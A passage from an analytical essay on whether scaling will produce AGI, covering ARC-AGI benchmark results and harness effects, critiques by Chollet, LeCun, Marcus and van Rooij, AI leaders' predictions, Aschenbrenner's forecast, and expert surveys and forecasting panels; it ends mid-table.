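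His tests, originally called ARC and now ARC-AGI-1, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A rule might be "keep only the largest shape and turn it blue". The test-taker then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

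Each feature of the puzzles corresponds to part of the definition. Each puzzle comes with few examples, so the test-taker has little experience to learn from. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The puzzles require only what children know by about the age of four, such as counting, simple shapes and the fact that objects persist, so a well-read test-taker has no advantage. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

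Scaling up pretraining raised these scores only slightly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models then grew enormously, but those that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly in March 2026. The paper's explanation is that these models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data.

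The breakthrough came in 2024 from two other methods. OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoned at length before answering. Competition entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. These results support Chollet's case against pretraining scaling, but the success of o1 and o3 also supports scaling in the broad sense, which includes longer reasoning.

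Some very small networks also do well. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card and solves 20%. Neither network can hold a conversation, so these results don't show that AGI can be small, but they do show that a network doesn't have to be large to learn from three examples.

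### Handling unfamiliar problems

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, combine several rules and take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones. In May 2025 the best models scored about 3%. By the end of the year Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, for $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54% with software that made the same model check and revise its answers, though the cost rose to $31 per puzzle. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

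This was a much faster rise than on ARC-AGI-1, but the ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models had practised. A company can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with software, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, few "new" ones differ much from those the model has seen. As evidence, the foundation points out that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the training data included ARC material, but not necessarily because the company prepared for the test, since many ARC puzzles are public.

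ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the private games are designed to differ from the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

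level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. A model that beats people gets a small, capped bonus. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25%, so a low score can reflect inefficient play rather than failure to finish the game.

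ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games describes what people can do as a group. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In April 2026 Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored over 90% on both older tests. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard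 harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the median person among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's memory management, Astra needed fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even models able to finish the games would still need more exploration than people, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

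Counting actions, however, leaves out both the money spent and what Astra had already learned in training. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted. Training matters because Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence concerns how much a system learns relative to its prior knowledge and experience. A system that has practised on thousands of similar games can therefore look more intelligent than it is.

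### How much of the gain came from scale

The harness made a large difference to Astra's scores. After each move, the standard harness deletes the model's private reasoning and keeps only the moves and the notes the model chose to write. OpenAI found that this harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The alternative harness keeps the reasoning and summarises old history instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. The table shows Astra's scores with each harness at different reasoning settings.

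| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory raises Astra's score by 36 percentage points at maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning and good memory beat Astra with maximum reasoning and the standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two changes.

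Some harnesses effectively give the model the answer. When researchers built one around three public games, it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. That seems right, since we wouldn't test people by erasing their memory after every move.

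But the 0.5% and 62.7% scores both came from the standard harness, so most of the gain between them must come from the models. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed.

Companies may also have trained models on similar games. The Decoder considers this plausible for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that ARC Prize released a preview in July 2025, so developers of earlier models had some opportunity too. A better clue comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar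 way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game. However, Witness is one person's benchmark, and the results don't show how Anthropic trained the model.

Larger pretraining runs alone probably explain little of the rise in ARC scores, since models that don't reason at length still do poorly on even the oldest of the tests. The evidence supports scaling in the broad sense better, because companies overcame a weakness that critics considered fundamental by adding reasoning and memory to language models instead of replacing them. However, these additions involved new methods as well as more compute, so the tests give little support to the idea that companies already had everything they needed in 2020.

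### Research without an answer key

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, partly because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that reasoning models can reliably automate work in a field, provided that the training data covers it well and there is a way to check the answers. They find it strange that models' reasoning depends so much on knowledge, since they think people can reason well about things they know little about. They propose looking for ways to separate reasoning from knowledge. They also expect progress from programs that improve a candidate solution step by step, using feedback on each version.

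Scientific research often fails the second condition, because nobody has the answer yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each paper. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

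Using unpublished papers was a good way to keep the agents from finding the answers online. The original authors knew the questions better than any other reviewer, but they may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the results contrast with OpenAI's claim that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous old problem in mathematics. A proof is either valid or not, whereas an AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

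The conjecture also shows that claims about missing abilities can quickly become outdated. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argued in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and that scaling would probably not change this. Less than a year later, correct new ideas from language models were no longer rare in mathematics. The post's argument about data remains stronger for therapy and negotiation, where models can't practise against software that checks their answers.

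### Continuing to learn after training

Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters when training ends, so a conversation with a user does not change them. A person who starts a job, by contrast, is usually much better at it a year later.

StarCraft shows why the ability to keep learning matters. AlphaStar's win rate levelled off within the top league, and some players suspected this was because its opponents were learning to beat it. The league had only about 200 members per region, so the same players met the program repeatedly, but AlphaStar couldn't learn to beat them.

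Making a frozen model larger doesn't let it change its parameters, so pretraining scaling can't provide this ability on its own. Defenders of current methods can answer that a model doesn't need to change its parameters if it can keep good notes. The harness results support this answer. OpenAI reports that Sol spent less time on each action and followed more coherent strategies once it could remember its earlier reasoning. Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

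However, people can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes. *PotARCin* (2026), which examines whether models can reuse the rules they infer on closely related ARC puzzles, points out that Chollet's "skill acquisition" means working out a rule within one task, not learning over months. Notes are also better suited to facts and plans than to the judgment people build through practice. A summary leaves things out, and the model must choose what to omit before it is clear what will matter later. As of 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

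Developers could also let a model's parameters change during use. Test-time training already does this for single puzzles. But a model that learned permanently from millions of users could also learn their mistakes, and its developers would have to keep checking that it remained safe. Companies can instead release a retrained model every few months, which works for skills that many customers need but less well for knowledge of one office.

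### Modelling the physical world

LeCun objects that large language models (LLMs) learn from text, which leaves out much of what people understand about the physical world. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." People learn by watching and moving that a cup will fall if they push it off a table, and they use this understanding to plan. He thinks AI needs a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next and what difference each possible action would make.

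Training on video is an obvious way to give an AI a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change, but video contains a lot of irrelevant detail. A program that predicts every pixel of a ball rolling across a lawn has to predict every blade of grass. Yann LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses each scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it can keep the ball's path and ignore the grass. He would combine this with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. An agent could then use its predictions to test actions before taking them.

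LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, is trying to build this. A robot using V-JEPA 2, an early version from Meta, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. Transformer notes that such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, so no one has yet shown that the approach can go further than language models.

Measurements of existing models give LeCun some support. METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about two minutes for making coffee, far shorter than its time horizon for software. But Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and used them to plan, which counts against any claim that foundation models can't learn how actions cause effects. These games were much easier to predict than water, cloth or other people, because nothing moved until Astra did and the same action in the same situation always had the same effect.

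The companies that LeCun criticises can pursue both approaches. Google DeepMind, for example, announced at the start of 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world. The missing ability might not matter under definitions of AGI that exclude physical tasks, unless office work depends on the same understanding of cause and effect. LeCun's supporters think it does, because planning how to enter a new market also requires predicting the results of one's actions.

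### Reliability

Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling laws measure how well models predict words, not how well they understand them. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) uses xAI's Grok 3 as an example. xAI said it had trained Grok 3 with 15 times the compute of Grok 2, but when Marcus tried the model, it invented an earthquake and couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. He doubted that longer reasoning would solve the problem, because companies were demonstrating it mainly in mathematics and coding, where software can produce large amounts of checked data.

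Finding out whether errors are becoming rarer requires error rates on the same tasks over time, not a few embarrassing answers. Scaling does reduce errors on many tests, but the practical question is whether it reduces them enough for long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it finishes only about 37% of such jobs. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90%.

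If the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, as in the earlier rule for time horizons, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Each doubling of the 50% time horizon also doubles the length of task the model can complete 99% of the time. Someone who needs 99% reliability would therefore see the same exponential progress as someone who accepts 50%, but between six and seven doublings later. Marcus's objection is more serious if some errors don't follow such a rule and models keep making occasional absurd mistakes even on the shortest tasks.

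Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. For example, a neural network might recognise the pieces on a chessboard while a conventional program keeps an exact record of their positions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra described the games in symbols and used those symbols to plan.

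Symbols evidently helped Astra, which supports Marcus's view, but his opponents can cite the same result. Astra wrote its symbols as text, and ARC Prize says it generated the notation on the fly rather than using a language that engineers had built for the games. If a neural network can learn to do this, it may not need a separate symbolic system. Marcus accepts that outsiders don't know how Astra works. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten difficult tasks. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had managed any of them.

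### A proof that human-like learning is intractable

These objections all depend on evidence that could change with the next model. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that learning from data cannot produce human-like thinking in any reasonable amount of time, a claim that no new model could overturn.

Their proof concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning. The learner receives examples of situations and of how people behave in them. It must find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance would:

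Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of suitable ones. If 4 out of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, a random choice succeeds 4% of the time, and the program has to succeed slightly more often than that. The required margin ε(n) may shrink as the size n of the situations grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learner may sometimes fail to find such a program, as long as its chance of finding one also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

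The theorem states that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time any general method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n. Doubling n from 50 to 100 multiplies the time by 8 if the time grows with the cube of n, but by about a million billion if the time doubles with each unit increase in n.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove this by linking AI-by-Learning to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already consider intractable. The task is to decide whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than chance. Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running the method on the data and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, neither does AI-by-Learning. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* concludes that any AI systems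 built in the short run are "at best decoys" of human thinking.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. The proof covers a method that must work for every possible distribution, including ones as hard to predict as a well-made secret code. Human behaviour is one particular distribution and is full of patterns, so it could be easy to learn even if the general problem is intractable.

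Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, and it would have to account for the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system learns most easily. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, summarised the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real systems, however, have such assumptions built in, because every network design favours some patterns over others.

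Language models also predict what people write better than chance, usually by a wide margin. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how quickly the difficulty grows as situations get larger, not about situations of any fixed size. But for the same reason, the theorem can't show that the situations people face are too large to learn from. So although it is a good argument against a method that could learn anything, it is a weak argument against AGI.

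### If a new paradigm is needed

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that AGI could be near even if language models lack something essential, because the next big discovery might come soon. He is responding to people who think language models have such a gap and often conclude that AGI is far away. Language models and the transformer architecture behind them date from 2017, nine years before he wrote. Modern deep learning, the broader method of training large neural networks, dates from about 2010. LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning without language models, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else, so the field might have to go back to roughly one of these two dates.

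Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. His figures fit a simple formula:

chance of waiting longer than t years = T / (T + t)

With T at nine years, the next discovery on the scale of the transformer has an even chance of arriving within nine years. It has a 25% chance of arriving within three, since the chance that it takes longer is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. For a discovery as important as deep learning, with T at 16 years, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take about that long.

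The estimate depends heavily on which discovery it counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks runs from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024. The wait for a 25% chance of another discovery would be more than 20 years if counted from the 1950s, and less than a year if counted from 2024. The estimate also assumes that one discovery is enough. If AGI needs two independent discoveries, and each has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of both arriving in that time is about 6%. The argument therefore supports the claim that a long delay isn't certain better than it supports any particular estimate of the delay.

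Alexander adds that a new method could spread faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. He expects them to keep scaling language models for as long as that works. If it stops working, he thinks they will try alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and progress will continue from about where it left off.

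Reasoning models are the best precedent for this. For years, larger pretraining runs made little progress on ARC-AGI-1, but scores rose quickly once companies trained models to reason at length. Companies added reasoning to existing language models, though, so they could keep everything the models had already learned. A design like LeCun's would replace much of that, and a company that adopted it might have to train for a long time before catching up.

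## What AI leaders predict, and what researchers and forecasters expect

Leaders of AI companies mostly expect AGI within a few years, and one of them thinks it has already arrived. In surveys, researchers tend to expect it around the middle of the century. The two groups disagree about scaling, but they are also predicting different events, so their dates conflict less than they seem to.

### The leaders' dates

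The table compares statements by six leaders. Altman's comes from his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). Amodei's comes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he uses the term "powerful AI" because he dislikes "AGI". Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spoke at Davos that month. R&D World quotes the other two, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia.

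| Leader | Date of statement | Standard | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 2026 | An AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth $1 billion | Already achieved |
| Musk | January 2026 | Smarter than any individual person | By the end of 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Perhaps in one to two years, perhaps much later |
| Brockman | 2026 | Able to do almost any intellectual task that people do at a computer | Within a couple of years |
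| Hassabis | January 2026 | All the cognitive abilities that people have | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| Altman | February 2025 | Increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields | No date |

Huang's standard is by far the lowest. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 of his app-building agents could build Nvidia. Nvidia employs far fewer than 100,000 people, so his answer implies that AGI has not arrived by Hassabis's standard.

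Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there". If that means the distance to AGI, as R&D World interprets it, the figure requires the strong form of the continuum assumption, in which distances can be measured and there is a definite endpoint. His prediction requires less. He expects AGI to be "jagged", but with even its weakest abilities good enough for almost any intellectual task at a computer, which could be true even if intelligence has no single scale. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, he hinted that the AGI era might be starting, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article.

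Musk's prediction that AI will be "smarter than any human" means little unless we can rank AI and people by intelligence. He added that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031, which also assumes that we can add up the intelligence of different people.

Hassabis sets the strictest standard for AGI of the six and predicts the latest date. In December 2025, he said that companies should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs besides scaling.

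### Altman's logarithm

Altman states the continuum assumption more plainly than the others. In *Three Observations*, he writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources are mainly training compute, data and the compute used for answering. With a base-10 logarithm, every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, whether spending rises from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion. Altman adds that a company can apparently spend any amount and keep getting predictable gains, and he cites the scaling laws as evidence.

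But the scaling laws predict a model's loss, so they support Altman's claim only if we know how loss translates into intelligence. In the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the first hundredfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by about 0.09, and the next by about 0.04. If intelligence rises in proportion to the fall in loss, it grows more slowly than the logarithm of compute.

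The steps become equal if we instead take the logarithm of the part of the loss that training can remove, because each hundredfold increase cuts that part by about 56%. Altman gives no reason to prefer this scale. Whether his claim is true could therefore depend on which reasonable measure of intelligence we use.

The logarithm is also a problem for investors, because each unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. Altman answers this with his third observation, that the value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". For example, suppose four successive models cost 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. If each is worth five times as much as the one before, their values are 1, 5, 25 and 125, so the return on each dollar halves every time. But if the multiplier doubles each time, from 5 to 10 to 20, the values are 1, 5, 50 and 1,000. The fourth model earns as much per dollar as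 the first, and a fifth would earn four times as much per dollar.

Altman concludes from this that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. His conclusion depends more on the third observation than on the logarithm, but he gives no evidence for that observation. His second observation, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, could encourage or discourage investment. Lower prices attract more users, but they also shorten the time during which a company can charge a premium for its newest model.

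### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei's essays describe another route to AGI, in which AI helps build better AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next models. He thinks AI could be building its successors by itself within one to two years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that such self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

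If he is right, the premise that nothing is out of scaling's reach is easier to meet. Scaling would only have to produce an AI good enough at research to work out how to add the abilities that scaling didn't supply directly.

Many researchers outside company leadership take this idea seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

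The size of the effect depends on how much further progress each improvement brings. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model, feedback sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of the same size. If the feedback is five times too weak, an improvement of 1 leads to another of 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.25. If it is ten times too weak, the total is about 1.11. In either case, AI would bring AGI somewhat closer without an explosion. Naam says that he could easily be wrong and that the field needs better data. The feedback could also strengthen as AI takes over more of the research.

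The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines one stage in this process, the "Automated Coder", as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition doesn't rely on a benchmark, but forecasting when the stage will arrive still does. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, so the forecast depended on what time horizons measure. The August 2026 update slightly shortened the group's timelines.

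### Signs of retreat from pure scaling

In early 2026, Altman said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find." He expected it to bring as large a gain as transformers did over LSTMs, an earlier kind of neural network. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus presents this as an admission that AGI requires such a breakthrough.

In the words Marcus quotes, Altman bets that a big improvement exists and suggests that researchers look for it with AI's help, but he doesn't say that AGI depends on finding it. Marcus contrasts the remark with Altman's earlier statement, written in January 2025, that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The two statements are compatible, because someone can know one way to build something and still expect to find a better one.

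Even so, the remark is a change of emphasis from *Three Observations*, where Altman attributed gains in intelligence to resources alone. Marcus has better support for his claim that faith in pure scaling has weakened among leaders in general, but he overstates it by counting Hassabis among those who have given up on the idea, since Hassabis still accepts that scaling might be enough.

Brockman's account shows how hard it has become to separate scaling from research. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a new pretraining run, codenamed Spud, drew on about two years of research. He also said better pretraining makes every later stage easier, because the model makes fewer mistakes as it learns by trial and error. OpenAI was evidently still scaling pretraining, but Brockman didn't credit the results to size alone.

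### Aschenbrenner's calculation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, attached an explicit date to the argument from scaling in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He then estimated how much scaling that progress had taken and how much more companies could manage by 2027.

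Aschenbrenner counted progress in factors of ten. Ten times the compute counts as one factor, and so does an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute. A thousand times the compute and a hundredfold gain from algorithms would therefore add up to five factors.

| Source of improvement | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2023 to 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 3.5 to 4 factors of ten | 2 to 3 |
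| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

He forecast about as much scaling as before, so he expected another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student. That would take models to expert level, so he thought it "strikingly plausible" that they could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He wrote that this forecast only required "believing in straight lines on a graph". He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing limitations that keep a model from using its abilities, for instance by giving it tools or time to reason.

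The date is sensitive to both the pace of progress and the distance to expert level. His best guess of five factors of ten in four years is a pace of 1.25 a year. At the slowest pace in his range, 0.75 a year, five factors would take until late 2029. If the distance to expert level is twice the distance from preschooler to high-school student, models need ten factors and wouldn't reach it until 2031, even at his best-guess pace.

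Aschenbrenner had no independent way to measure that distance. School stages give a ranking, but a ranking doesn't imply that equal amounts of compute produce equal steps. The ranking also obscures uneven abilities. A preschooler can remember yesterday and find the way around a room, which GPT-4 could not do.

His forecast of the inputs has held up fairly well. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, compute and algorithms together add about 1.1 factors of ten a year, or a little over four in the four years after GPT-4. That is within his range but slightly below his best guess. He was also right that unhobbling would matter. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after his essay, and better memory later made a large difference to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

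It is harder to say whether models are becoming experts on Aschenbrenner's schedule. By late 2026 they had proved new mathematical results, which is well beyond what a smart high-school student could do. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made no substantial progress on open-ended research questions, which are closer to the work he had in mind. Those agents used models older than Astra, and his forecast extends to the end of 2027.

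### What the surveys asked

In a survey for a report on the future of AI research, AAAI asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to yield AGI, and 76% doubted it. About 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The report covers 17 topics, and respondents chose which ones to answer questions about (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, such as robotics, and warns that this group was self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 people, who may have been unusually interested in the subject.

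The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% of respondents also saw a large role for symbolic methods in any system that approaches human reasoning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, criticised companies for investing so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand it, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*.

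The survey question has no date, so the answers don't show when these researchers expect AGI. Someone who expects a design like LeCun's to produce AGI in 2032 would answer "very unlikely", and so would someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers to estimate how likely high-level machine intelligence is by various years, assuming that science continues without major disruption. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, quotes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" and points out that the definition is demanding because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones.

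AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, says the group invited researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, leaving 1,580 people after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

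AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the even-odds date was 2098. It is strange that this date is later than the one for tasks, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the similar gap in the 2023 survey by saying that full automation also requires deployment, but that question, too, was only about what would be feasible. People may be more cautious when they think about whole occupations, such as nursing, than when they think about abstract tasks. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey don't fully understand the difference either.

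Each date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgment. Averaging can produce a date that nobody believes in, and a small change in the answers can move that date by decades. If 51% of researchers are sure that AGI will come by 2035 and the rest are sure that it won't come this century, the average probability reaches 50% by 2035, but if the first group is only 49%, it doesn't reach 50% before 2100.

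### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Its question about AGI, asked in April and May 2026, is unusually precise. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

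The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Including it lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to about 40% (80% × 50%). By the same calculation, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

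The question is also about what the panel will think, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI exists. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report because it had misreported answers to a similar question about the panel's later judgment. The difference matters because a forecaster who is certain that progress won't be rapid might still expect 30% of the panel to describe it that way in 2030.

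Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. One, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a common-sense test and the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The other requires a system to pass a longer Turing test with images and sound, score highly on exam and programming questions, and be able to assemble a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates of the time until AGI have fallen from about 50 years to about five. The table gives the forecasts shown on the site in July 2026 alongside the survey results.

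| Source | What has to happen | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
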